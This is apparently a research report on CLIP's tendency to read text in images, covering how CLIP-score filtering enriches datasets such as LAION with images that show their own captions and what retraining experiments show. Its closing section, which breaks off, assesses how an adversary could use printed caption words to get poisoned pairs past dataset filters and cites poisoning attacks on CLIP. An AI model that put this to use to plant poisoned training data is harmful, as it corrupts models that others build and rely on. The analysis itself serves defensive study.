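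Hufe and colleagues confirmed with a word-recognition test that these heads help CLIP read. The model chooses the word shown in an image from either a shorter or a longer list of candidates. When they switched off the eight such heads in ViT-B, its accuracy on the shorter list fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent. Across all models and both lists, accuracy fell by about 8 to 30 percentage points. The models, especially the larger ones, could still recognize many of the words.

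The heads also respond to text that was already in the photographs. Hufe and colleagues found that the ViT-B head with the strongest preference for text also had high attention to the patches for some of the original ImageNet-100 photographs. These photographs contained watermarks and copyright tags. This makes the finding more relevant to web datasets, where such marks are common.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They argue that searching by attention gets noisier in deeper models and doesn't establish what information a head picks up. They instead trained a separate dictionary of features for each head and looked at which images activated each feature. Some features responded to images that looked alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats. Others responded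 to images that had little in common except similar words. In most heads, the great majority of features were of one kind.

Liu and colleagues' first measure for finding the reading heads uses CLIP to judge whether the images that activate a feature are alike. It assumes that CLIP groups images by what they depict, but CLIP can also match images by their words, which would make a text feature look more like an object feature. Their second measure avoids this problem by testing whether more attention to the text patches would strengthen a feature. When they redirected the attention of the selected heads away from the patches, accuracy on images with misleading text improved by up to 46.9 percent across five CLIP models and four tests, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than about 1 percent. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong reduces that loss further.

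These experiments measure how CLIP classifies images with misleading text, while LAION's filter scored images whose text often agreed with the caption. The same heads probably raise the score when the text and caption agree, but the accuracy figures can't be converted into a change in CLIP score. The heads that Hufe and colleagues found in OpenCLIP also don't show which heads process text in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. An auditor could locate those heads in ViT-B/32 and rescore a sample of LAION pairs with them switched off. This would avoid the damage from painting over the text because it leaves every pixel unchanged, but it would miss the effect of any text processing in the remaining heads.

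## Working out how a threshold changes the mix of images

A threshold can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in which pairs pass the filter. Painting over caption words lowers CLIP scores by about 0.035 on average, which is small compared with a typical score of 0.3. But if many pairs score just below the threshold, an extra 0.035 is enough to put a lot of them above it.

### An invented example

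The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 20 percent of the pairs in a pool have caption text in the image (text pairs) and the rest do not (plain pairs). The plain pairs' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Caption text adds 0.035 to a pair's score, so the text pairs have a mean of 0.275 and the same standard deviation.

At a threshold of 0.28, a plain pair has to score one standard deviation above its group's mean, and 15.9 percent do. A text pair has to score only an eighth of a standard deviation above its group's mean, and 45.0 percent do. Out of 1,000 pairs, the filter keeps 127 of the 800 plain pairs and 90 of the 200 text pairs. Text pairs make up 20 percent of the pool but 41 percent of the kept set.

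| Threshold | Plain pairs that pass | Text pairs that pass | Share of pool kept | Text pairs in the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 30.9% | 64.6% | 37.6% | 34% |
| 0.28 | 15.9% | 45.0% | 21.7% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 6.7% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 50% |
| 0.32 | 2.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 59% |

A stricter threshold keeps fewer pairs of both kinds, but it removes plain pairs faster.

### The general formula

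Let *p* be the share of text pairs in the pool, *b* the share of text pairs that pass and *a* the share of plain pairs that pass. The share of text pairs in the kept set is

$$k = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)\,a}$$

It is often easier to work with odds, the number of text pairs per plain pair:

$$\frac{k}{1-k} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

Filtering multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates. In the example, the odds in the pool are 0.25. At a threshold of 0.28, the ratio is 2.84, which raises the odds to 0.71, or a share of 41 percent. At 0.32, the ratio is 5.73, which raises the odds to 1.43, or a share of 59 percent.

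To see why the ratio grows, take a single score *s* and compare the proportion of text pairs that have it with the proportion of plain pairs that do. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, where plain pairs have mean μ and text adds *d*, the ratio of these proportions is

$$r(s) = \exp\left(\frac{d\,(s-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio *r*(*s*) rises with the score, from 1.6 at 0.28 to 3.9 at 0.32 in the example. The ratio of pass rates, *b*/*a*, is the average of *r*(*s*) over the plain pairs above the threshold. Raising the threshold removes the lowest values from that average, so *b*/*a* rises.

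The argument depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the number of pairs fell by a constant percentage with each step up in score, as in an exponential distribution, the ratio of pass rates would be the same at every threshold in that range. The filter would still favor text pairs, but a stricter threshold would not favor them more. An auditor should therefore plot the upper part of the pool's scores before assuming that a stricter threshold makes the problem worse.

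The formula can also be used to calculate the share before filtering from the share after it. In 33.4 percent of LAION-2B pairs, the image contains text from its caption. If the ratio of pass rates had been 2.84, as in the example, the share in the pool before filtering would have been 15 percent. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the ratio for LAION's pool.

### How realistic are the numbers?

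The size of the effect depends on the text's advantage relative to the spread of the scores, and the example probably makes that spread too small. Its plain pairs average 0.301 after filtering, which is 0.021 above the threshold. In LAION-2B, images without text average 0.322, which is 0.042 above. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.08 and lowering the mean to 0.20 reproduces that average and still lets 15.9 percent of plain pairs pass at 0.28. With the same advantage of 0.035, text pairs then make up only 31 percent of the kept set, or 35 percent if the threshold rises to 0.32. Other distributions could produce the same average, so these figures aren't an estimate for LAION either.

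The example also gives every text pair the same advantage, but some gain far more than others. Suppose the advantage still averages 0.035 but varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.04, independently of the rest of the score. The pairs with the largest gains would then dominate the highest scores. With the example's original distribution, text pairs would make up 42 percent of the kept set at a threshold of 0.28 and 70 percent at 0.32.

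The advantage varies in LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues found an average score of 0.319 for images whose score rises when the text is painted over, and 0.339 for the other images with text. All images with text average 0.336, so about one in six belong to the first group, assuming the averages come from comparable samples.

The 0.035 may also be the wrong number. It is the score difference between the same image with and without its caption words, while the formula requires the difference between text pairs and plain pairs in the pool. If the pictures in text pairs match their captions less well, as a plain book cover might, the advantage is smaller. With an advantage of 0.02 in the original example, text pairs would make up 33 percent of the kept set at a threshold of 0.28 and 42 percent at 0.32.

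The advantage looks much smaller among the kept pairs than in the pool, because the filter removes the low scores from both groups. In the example, the two groups' means are 0.035 apart in the pool but only 0.009 apart after filtering at 0.28. The gap of 0.0135 between LAION-2B images with and without text could therefore reflect a much larger gap in the pool.

### Fixed thresholds and "keep the top 30 percent"

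Some filters keep a set percentage of the pool instead of everything above a set score. DataComp's CLIP-score filter, for example, keeps the top 30 percent of CommonPool. For a given pool and CLIP model, each percentage corresponds to a score, so the two methods are equivalent. In the invented example, keeping the top 30 percent sets the threshold at about 0.269, and text pairs make up 37 percent of the pairs kept.

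The methods differ when the model changes. According to *Who's in and who's out?*, the top 30 percent of CommonPool starts at 0.281 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but at 0.243 for its larger ViT-L/14. Someone who applied LAION's 0.28 to scores from ViT-L/14 would filter much more strictly than intended. A percentage avoids this mistake. (The 0.281 may also be the source of the incorrect threshold that some papers give for LAION.)

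A fixed threshold and a percentage rule also differ when the pool changes. Under a fixed threshold, whether a plain pair passes depends only on its own score, so adding text pairs to the pool has no effect. Under a percentage rule, it also depends on the scores of the other pairs. If text pairs made up 40 percent of the invented pool instead of 20 percent, the top 30 percent would start at 0.277, and the pass rate of plain pairs would fall from 23.5 to 17.9 percent even though their scores stayed the same.

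Neither a fixed threshold nor a percentage cutoff is inherently stricter. On CommonPool, a ViT-B/32 threshold of 0.28 keeps nearly the same pairs as taking the top 30 percent by that model's scores. LAION's full rule for English data keeps far fewer because it also requires an English caption. *Devil in the Number* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes for DataComp's small pool of 12.8 million pairs: 1.3 million under the LAION rule, 3.8 million for the top 30 percent and 5.1 million for the top 40 percent. If you compare the first two sizes without accounting for the language requirement, the fixed threshold looks about three times as strict.

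A percentage cutoff can also apply to data that has already been filtered. For example, one baseline in *T-MARS* keeps the half of LAION with the highest CLIP scores. In the invented example, keeping the top half of the pairs that passed 0.28 raises the share of text pairs from 41 to 50 percent.

### Evidence from LAION, CC12M and MMC4

If text in images raises CLIP scores, pairs whose scores depend more on that text should be more common at the top of the ranking. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their sets of 3 million LAION-2B pairs, the average original score rises from 0.319 in the set that depends least on text to 0.376 in the set that depends most.

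Part of this rise comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the sets. They used the drop in score when the text is removed, and anything that happens to raise the original score also increases that drop. In addition, a pair with a poorly matching picture can pass the filter only if its text raises the score a lot, while a pair with a good picture can pass either way. This helps explain why pairs with a drop of at least 0.3 have an average score only 0.057 higher.

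Lin and colleagues also counted text in CC12M, the dataset selected without CLIP scores, and in Multimodal C4 (MMC4). MMC4 consists of web documents with images placed among the text, and its makers used CLIP to match each image to a passage.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images counted | 1,985,284,122 | 9,230,079 | 527,156,206 |
| Images with text | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Exact overlap, all images | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
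| Exact overlap, images with text | 28.2% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Fuzzy overlap, all images | 30.5% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Fuzzy overlap, images with text | 55.8% | 43.0% | 31.3% |

For CC12M and MMC4, Lin and colleagues print the two middle rates in the opposite order, giving 15.94 and 15.70 percent as the exact overlap in images with text. This must be a mistake, because the rate for all images has to equal the rate for images with text multiplied by the share of images that have text, as it does for LAION-2B. For CC12M, 16.75 percent times 0.371 gives the reported 6.21 percent, while 15.94 percent would give 5.9 percent. For MMC4, the printed order would give 7.9 percent instead of the reported 2.88 percent. This report's table swaps the two rates for both datasets, which makes every figure agree.

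LAION-2B's exact overlap rate is 2.5 times CC12M's. Text is 1.5 times as common in LAION-2B's images, and among images with text, the overlap rate is 1.7 times as high. Both differences are in the direction CLIP filtering would produce.

They could also come from the rules used to build CC12M. *The Devil is in the Details* (Yu, Tian et al., 2023) lists it among the datasets that select captions by length and parts of speech, and images by format and shape. A rule that prefers well-formed descriptions could remove strings of product names and book titles, which are the captions likely to be printed in the image. CC12M's filter would then explain part of the gap between CC12M and LAION-2B.

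MMC4 is even harder to compare. Its overlap rate is low largely because its passages are much longer than LAION's captions. MMC4 also used CLIP differently, to decide where in a document an image belongs. Half of its images contain text, which is close to the LAION-2B figure, but this can't be attributed to CLIP without the same count for the images it was drawn from.

### Looking at a pool before and after filtering

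A clean test requires counting the images that contain their own captions in a single pool, before and after filtering. CommonPool makes this possible. Several studies have examined what CLIP-score filtering keeps from it, but none of them reports that count.

The closest evidence comes from looking at samples. *HYPE* (2024), a paper on another way of filtering image-text data, displays pairs from DataComp's small pool in order of CLIP score, and images with text become more common as the score rises. Because the pool had not been filtered by CLIP, these examples support the arithmetic more directly than the samples from LAION do, but they don't measure how common such images are at each score.

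Yu and colleagues scored images from DataComp's medium pool after flipping them horizontally. Flipping turns printed words into mirror writing, which CLIP reads poorly, but leaves most objects recognizable. A deck plan of the cruise ship Disney Fantasy scored 0.401 before flipping and 0.079 after. The other five examples scored between 0.40 and 0.48 before flipping and between 0.14 and 0.18 after. If the original scores come from ViT-L/14, as the flipped ones do, all six images would pass the 0.243 threshold before flipping and fail it afterward. Yu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

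They also compared random samples from their final dataset with samples from DataComp's best baseline, which combines ordinary CLIP scores with another filter. Their samples had visibly fewer images with text, which they attribute to the flipped score. That is plausible, but they had also removed near-duplicates and selected images similar to those in the evaluation tasks, and either step could also have changed the amount of text.

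Text in an image doesn't always help the pair pass. Yu and colleagues suspect that CLIP filtering discards many images that show digits. A house number in a photograph captioned "front door", for example, matches nothing in the caption. An audit should count images that contain text from their captions separately from images that contain any text, because a filter could raise the share of the first group while removing many images whose text isn't in the caption.

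Xu and colleagues counted numbers in captions, not in images. Captions with numbers made up 47.6 percent of the top 40 percent of the small pool and 48.6 percent of the top 30 percent, so the stricter cutoff raised their share slightly. These figures imply that they made up 44.6 percent of the pairs ranked between the two cutoffs. Checking whether the numbers were also printed in the images would require the images themselves, and the table has no figure for the unfiltered pool.

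*Who's in and who's out?*, by Rachel Hong and colleagues, is the fullest audit of what a CLIP filter keeps. They scored the 12.8 million pairs of the small pool with ViT-L/14 and kept the 3.84 million that scored above 0.243. They compared pass rates by the language of the caption, the website and the people apparently shown or mentioned. Their results show how a threshold changes the mix of a real dataset, though they didn't set out to study text in images.

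English captions made up 35.5 percent of a random sample from the pool, and 48 percent of them passed, compared with 30 percent of captions overall. They therefore make up about 57 percent of the kept set (0.355 × 0.48/0.30). About 20 percent of captions in other languages passed, so the English pass rate was 2.4 times as high, not far from the ratio of 2.84 in the invented example.

Smaller differences in pass rates also change the mix. In a sample of about 11,000 images with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labeled 42.1 percent more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterward. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points. Together, these figures imply pass rates of about 24.8 percent for faces labeled female and 28.6 percent for faces labeled male. The software can mislabel faces, and a second method based on CLIP's image vectors found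 a smaller difference, 25 versus 28 percent.

Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, by 20 percentage points. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell each other worksheets and other materials, was also among the 20 large sites with the highest pass rates. Many of its images are worksheets, which may pass because their printed titles match their captions. This probably does not explain why most stock photos pass, since they tend to have careful descriptions. A high pass rate alone is therefore not a sign that a site's images contain their captions.

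Hong and colleagues warn that a difference in pass rates between groups of images doesn't prove that the trait separating them caused it, since one group may come from sites that write better alt text. The same caution applies to caption text, because online shops and publishers may print product names in their images and also write accurate captions. Counting images with caption text before and after filtering would show whether they become more common, but not how much of the increase comes from CLIP reading the text.

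An auditor can measure both with one sample. The auditor draws pairs at random from CommonPool, reads the text in their images, scores them and records which pass the threshold. The auditor then paints over the caption words, scores the pairs again and counts how many text pairs no longer pass the same threshold, using borrowed outlines as a control for damage to the picture. A sample of 10,000 pairs would be enough for the main result. Keeping the top 30 percent leaves about 3,000 pairs, and a share of 40 percent among them has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Both counts need to cover the same downloaded images, because links stop working. In 2023, Yu and colleagues could download only 120.7 million of the medium pool's 128 million images.

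## Retraining CLIP and measuring how well it reads text

CLIP models can learn to read from images that contain their own captions. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B. Models trained only on images with text were better at matching printed words, but much worse at recognizing objects, than models trained on random or text-free images. Filtering by CLIP score seems to strengthen this tendency to read, but CLIP models also develop it from web data that no CLIP model has filtered.

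### Why the loss rewards reading

Suppose some cue in an image adds *d* to the score of the right caption and leaves its scores with the other captions in the batch unchanged. At temperature τ, the cue multiplies the right caption's odds against each rival by

$$e^{d/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that OpenAI allowed, a cue that raises the cosine similarity between an image and its caption by 0.03 multiplies the odds that CLIP matches the image to that caption rather than another by *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20. Judging by experiments in which the text was painted over, printed words add roughly 0.03 to the similarity for the average LAION-2B image with text.

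A factor of 20 matters because the batch is so large. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size OpenAI used, an image might score 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with each of the others. The right caption is then about 22,000 times as probable as any other single caption, but there are 32,767 others, so its probability is only 0.40. Raising its score to 0.33 increases the probability to 0.93 and reduces the image's contribution to the image-to-caption half of the loss, before averaging, from 0.91 to 0.07.

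Few visual cues distinguish an image's caption from the others in a batch as well as text printed in the image does. If a batch contains many book covers, recognizing an image as a book cover raises its score with all of their captions, while the printed title usually matches only one. A printed word that many captions share, such as "sale", helps much less.

Reading can also reduce what the model learns from the rest of the image. In the half of the loss that compares one image with all the captions, the gradient that raises the right caption's score is proportional to (1 − *p*)/τ, where *p* is that caption's probability. In the example, the printed words raise *p* from 0.40 to 0.93, which makes this gradient about nine times smaller. If the title already identifies a book, training teaches the model little about what the cover shows.

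The size of the reward depends on the temperature. At 0.07, where OpenAI's training started, the same cue multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, observed this shortcut in the loss. They trained CLIP models at Apple and compared the loss on 100 random batches, which included images with text, with the loss on 100 batches of images without text. Models trained on the original data had a lower loss on the random batches. Two other models, one trained only on text-free images and one trained on images with blurred text, had a higher loss on the random batches. The model trained on blurred text used the same pairs as one of the original models, so legible words, rather than some other property of those pairs, probably made them easier to match.

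### Training on subsets of LAION-2B

Lin and colleagues selected training sets of 3 million or 12 million pairs by whether the image contained text, the caption overlap rate, or how far the CLIP score fell when they painted over the text. They trained each model from scratch with the OpenCLIP software, using batches of 4,096 pairs for the smaller sets and 8,192 for the larger ones. The image encoder was either ViT-B, a transformer, or ResNet-50, an older convolutional network.

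The main test was zero-shot classification, in which a model not trained on the task picks the category name that scores highest with an image. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.001. The last column averages 38 classification and retrieval tasks from the DataComp benchmark.

| 12 million pairs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B | 38 tasks, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
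| Random | 0.360 | 0.314 | 0.351 |
| Images without text | 0.409 | 0.370 | 0.364 |
| Only images with text | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.225 |

A random set of 12 million LAION-2B pairs contains about 5.4 million images without text. The text-free set has more than twice as many, but training on it raises ImageNet accuracy by only 5 to 6 percentage points. The much larger fall in the last row shows that a model learns little about objects when it is trained only on images with text.

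Most of the harm comes from text that repeats the caption, not from image text in general. The next table shows ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B models trained only on images that contain text.

| Caption overlap rate | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.132 | 0.302 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

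A model trained on pairs whose image text shares no exact word with the caption did about as well as one trained on random pairs, which reached 0.131 and 0.314. Extra data does not make up for a high overlap rate, since 12 million pairs with a rate of at least 0.3 produced a worse model than 3 million random pairs.

Selecting by the drop in CLIP score gave a similar result. With 12 million pairs, ViT-B reached 0.277 on ImageNet when removing the text raised the pairs' scores, 0.068 when it lowered them by at least 0.1, and 0.011 when it lowered them by at least 0.3. Pairs whose scores depended on caption words were worse still. In the 3-million sets where painting over the text raised the score, ViT-B reached 0.123 if Lin and colleagues had removed all the text, but 0.079 if they had removed only the caption words. (Their table of 12-million results for caption words merely repeats the 3-million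 figures.)

These sets also had progressively higher original CLIP scores, so the highest-scoring pairs made the worst training data here. But Lin and colleagues chose the pairs for their dependence on text, so this does not mean that high scores are bad in general.

The runs also don't prove that learning to read prevented the models from learning to recognize objects, because changing the overlap rate also changes what the pictures show. Pairs with a rate of 1 are likely to include many book covers and posters, and few photographs of the animals and household objects in ImageNet. A model trained on them might do badly on ImageNet even if it could not read. Separating the two explanations requires training on the same pairs with and without legible text, as Cao and colleagues did on a larger scale.

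### How well the retrained models read

Lin and colleagues measured text spotting with the synthetic-word test, which scores an image of a word against a caption containing the same word. They also used two million real image-caption pairs from LAION-2B. Half of these pairs had no text in the image. In the other half, the CLIP score fell by at least 0.2 when the caption words were removed from the image.

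Models trained only on images with text gave the synthetic words higher scores than models trained on random or text-free images. On the real pairs, models trained with more parrot captions generally gave higher scores to the pairs that depended on caption words and lower scores to those without text. The models that read text better also did better on MNIST's handwritten digits, and BLIP models trained on text-heavy data improved at some tasks that require reading.

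However, the models' synthetic-word scores did not rise consistently with the overlap rate at either 3 million or 12 million pairs.

Lin and colleagues suggest that caption length may explain the result. Captions with higher overlap rates tend to be shorter, so a set with a rate of 1 may give the model fewer words to read per pair. This is plausible, but testing it would require sets that differ in overlap rate and have captions of the same length.

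Two other explanations are possible. Every pair with a rate of 0.3 or more already has caption words in the image, so a stricter cutoff may add little. The average score may also be a poor measure of how well a model reads. Training rewards a model for scoring the right caption above the other captions, so a model could get better at telling words apart without giving the right word a higher score. Having each model pick the printed word from a long list would test the second explanation.

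CLIP models trained on pairs selected by the drop in score read text better than those trained on pairs selected by overlap rate. An auditor can therefore use the overlap rate to describe a dataset, but not to predict how strongly a model trained on it will rely on printed words.

### The same experiment on CC12M

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3-million-pair subsets of CC12M, whose makers did not filter by CLIP score.

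| Training set | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Synthetic words, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B | Synthetic words, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without text | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.151 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.205 | 0.186 | 0.142 | 0.127 |
| Only images with text | 0.161 | 0.220 | 0.113 | 0.148 |

The synthetic-word score rises with the share of images that contain text, for both kinds of encoder. The models in each column of the table have the same design, amount of data and source, so differences in their scores are easier to interpret than differences between released models. These differences indicate that a model can learn to read from captions selected without CLIP.

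The model trained on the text-free set scored 0.121, but the test has no baseline of mismatched words, so this score does not show that the model can read. The text detector may also have missed some words in the training images.

Training on images with text lowers accuracy less with CC12M than with LAION-2B. ResNet-50 reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy when trained on random sets of 3 million pairs from the two datasets, 0.205 and 0.204. When trained only on images with text, it reached 0.161 with CC12M and 0.071 with LAION-2B. The lower overlap rate in CC12M probably accounts for part of this gap, and its rules for selecting captions may account for more. Lin and colleagues conclude that CC12M is not significantly biased towards parrot captions. This fits the small loss in accuracy, but the synthetic-word scores show that the text in CC12M's images still affects what a model learns.

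### Comparing released models

Lin and colleagues also gave the synthetic-word test to several larger models. The scores are hard to interpret alone, so the table below also shows results from a test with misleading words. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The model chooses between the object's name and the written word, and its score is how often it picks the object's name. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing with the color of the note.

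| Model and training data | Synthetic-word score | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.317 | 96.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 0.368 | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| DataComp medium pool, unfiltered | 0.268 | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| DataComp large pool, unfiltered | 0.338 | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Text-free LAION subset, 107 million pairs | 0.163 | Not tested | Not tested |

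The OpenAI and OpenCLIP rows are for ViT-B/32. The DataComp rows are based on the assumption that both groups used the same released models, ViT-B/32 for the medium pool and ViT-B/16 for the large one.

The two tests rank the models differently. OpenCLIP gives printed words higher scores than OpenAI CLIP does, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence of a stronger bias towards text. But handwritten words lower OpenCLIP's accuracy by 24 percentage points and OpenAI CLIP's by 36. The model from DataComp's medium pool averages 0.268 on synthetic words, but handwritten words do not lower its accuracy.

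Raw cosine similarities can't be compared directly across models, because the training loss depends only on differences between scores. The test with misleading words avoids this problem by comparing two scores that the same model gives the same image. But it measures whether the word outweighs the object, not how well the model reads, so a model could read the word perfectly and still score the object higher.

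A fairer synthetic-word test would subtract each model's average score for mismatched words from its score for matching words, then divide by the spread of the mismatched scores. Without this adjustment, we can't tell from the scores of 0.368 and 0.317 which model reads better.

A model does not need CLIP-filtered data to learn to read. The large pool's score of 0.338 suggests that unfiltered web captions are enough, but the same lack of a baseline makes it weak evidence. The misleading words provide better evidence, since they lower the accuracy of the model trained on this pool by 9 points when handwritten and by 16 when typed onto the photograph. A larger model, ViT-L/14, trained on DataComp's largest unfiltered pool, loses 25 points to handwritten words. OpenAI's models are also among the most easily misled, and OpenAI gathered their training data with search queries, not a CLIP filter.

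### The text-free set of 107 million pairs

The last model in the table is a new CLIP model that Lin and colleagues trained on a subset of LAION-2B intended to avoid the text shortcut. They discarded every image in which they had detected text, then kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetics score, an automatic estimate of how attractive the image is, above 0.45. Finally, they removed duplicates within each visual cluster, which left 107,166,507 pairs.

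According to the census, about 901 million LAION-2B images have no detected text. The set contains only 12 percent of them because the later steps removed the rest.

The model's average synthetic-word score is 0.163, about half of OpenAI CLIP's. Its accuracy is 0.526 on ImageNet and 0.443 across the 38 tasks, compared with 0.666 and 0.565 for OpenCLIP. Lin and colleagues conclude that a CLIP model can perform well without the bias towards text. They acknowledge that some parrot captions remain because text detection is imperfect.

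The comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing images with text, because OpenCLIP trained on about 20 times as many pairs and the new set also differs in its CLIP threshold, aesthetics filter and removal of duplicates. An equal-size control would apply the same other steps to LAION-2B but keep images with text, then draw 107 million pairs at random. The runs with 12 million pairs suggest that training on the text-free set would give higher ImageNet accuracy than training on this control, but those runs used less data and none of the extra steps.

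### Different filters on the same pool

The clearest evidence about CLIP filtering comes from models trained on different selections from the same pool. Westerhoff and colleagues tested seven ViT-B/16 models trained on DataComp's large pool. According to their labels, the models had the same batch size and amount of training, about a billion samples.

| Filter | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
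|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| Basic rules | 98.6% | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| Caption overlaps with ImageNet categories | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| Image overlaps with ImageNet categories | 98.5% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| DataComp's best baseline, which includes CLIP score | 98.2% | 80.1% | 69.5% |
| LAION's rule | 97.6% | 79.2% | 65.7% |
| CLIP score | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

All three filters that use the CLIP score make the model easier to mislead, while the other three make it slightly harder. With a CLIP-score filter, handwritten words lower accuracy by 27 points, about three times as much as without a filter. Discarding part of the pool is not enough to explain the larger drop, since the other filters do that too.

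The result also holds on RTA-100, which Azuma and Matsui (2023) introduced in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. It contains 1,000 photographs with misleading words on sticky notes. The model trained on unfiltered data classifies 87.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 72.9 percent for the model trained on data filtered by LAION's rule and 71.5 percent for the one trained on data from the CLIP-score filter.

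Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that models trained on filtered data inherit the scoring model's tendency to be misled by text in images. DataComp's CLIP-score filter uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which picks the right object only 40.1 percent of the time when a handwritten word is present. LAION's filter uses ViT-B/32, which is right 60.8 percent of the time, and the model trained on LAION's selection is also harder to mislead than the one trained on DataComp's. But the two selections also differ in language and size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring model.

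The results link CLIP filtering to the effect of misleading words, but they don't show that extra caption text is the cause, because nobody has reported how much caption text each filtered set contains. Another possible cause is that cleaner pairs help a model learn everything faster, including reading. With 1,162 photographs, sampling error is about 2 to 3 points, much smaller than the main differences. But each row represents a single trained model, so this error doesn't include variation between training runs.

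The effect depends on the scale of training. On DataComp's medium pool, handwritten words change accuracy by less than 2 points with any filter, probably because the models have had too little training to read well. With ViT-L/14 and the largest pool, the CLIP-score filter still makes a large difference, but LAION's rule does not consistently make one.

| Filter on the largest pool, ViT-L/14 | Handwritten word | Typed word |
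|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| LAION's rule | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| CLIP score | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Comparisons between models of different designs are less reliable. Among models trained on LAION-2B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that those with smaller image patches were generally easier to mislead. ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, was right 74.7 percent of the time, while ViT-B/16 was right 69.2 percent of the time. Total model size made no noticeable difference.

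### Removing or blurring text in a billion pairs

The 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues has the equal-size control that the 107-million-pair set lacks. They started with 1.1 billion pairs, most of them from a web crawl modeled on earlier collections, including OpenAI's. A text detector found text in about 40 percent of the images. They discarded these, which left 0.7 billion pairs, and used a random sample of the same size from the original data as the control. They also made a version that kept all 1.1 billion pairs but blurred the detected text until people could not read it.

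All four models are ViT-B/16s trained for 340,000 steps with batches of about 32,000 pairs. To test the models with misleading words, the researchers added the name of a category easily confused with the correct one to each of ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random sample, 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
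| Images without text, 0.7 billion | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Text blurred, 1.1 billion | 68.3% | 45.8% |

Discarding images with text raised ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points over a random sample of the same size, and raised accuracy on images with misleading words by 33 points. The model trained on images without text lost only 2 points when misleading words appeared. With the larger ViT-L/14, the gain in ordinary accuracy shrank to 1.2 points, while the gain with misleading words was 34 points.

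Blurring helped much less, perhaps because the detector missed some words. If it found one word on a poster but missed another, discarding the image removed both. Blurring left the missed word legible, so the model could still learn to read from it.

The model trained on the blurred set, which contains the same pictures as the original data, did no better on ordinary ImageNet images than the model trained on the original data. This suggests that discarding images with text helped largely because it removed less useful pairs, rather than because reading had kept the model from learning about objects. The evidence is not conclusive, because blurring leaves captions that name words no longer visible, and this noise could cancel any benefit of stopping the model from reading.

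Cao and colleagues also tested released ViT-B/16 models. On ImageNet images with misleading typed words, where the models choose among 1,000 categories, OpenAI's was right 31.7 percent of the time and LAION's 29.4 percent. On the handwritten sticky notes, where there are only two choices, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was right 39.7 percent of the time and the LAION-2B version 69.2 percent. The ranking of two released models can therefore depend on the test. A better way to learn how a dataset affects a model is to compare models of the same design, trained for the same time on different selections from one pool.

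## Judging whether an adversary could secure inclusion of chosen pairs

Anyone who runs a website can write an image's alt text and print the same words in the image. Since matching words raise the CLIP score, an adversary might use them to get a poisoned pair into a dataset. A poisoned pair is an image-text pair planted in training data to change what the trained model does. The printed words probably give such a pair a good chance of passing a CLIP filter like LAION's, but they help little or not at all with the other steps between a web page and a training set.

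Most research on poisoning CLIP assumes that the poisoned pairs have already passed those steps. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) presents a defense against an adversary whose pairs make up at most 0.05 percent of the training data in one kind of attack and 0.15 percent in another. In LAION-2B, that would be about 1.2 million and 3.5 million pairs. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) makes the same assumption. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) limit the adversary to between 1 and 10,000 pairs and state that inclusion is not guaranteed. But they measure their success rate of up to 95.83 percent on training data that contains the poisoned pairs, so it doesn't account for the risk that the pairs are never included.

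### The gates between a web page and a training set

The order of the gates varies between datasets, and some datasets skip a few.

| Gate | What decides it | Does caption text in the image help? |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Whether the crawler captures the page | No |
| Download | Whether the dataset's makers try the link and the server responds | No |
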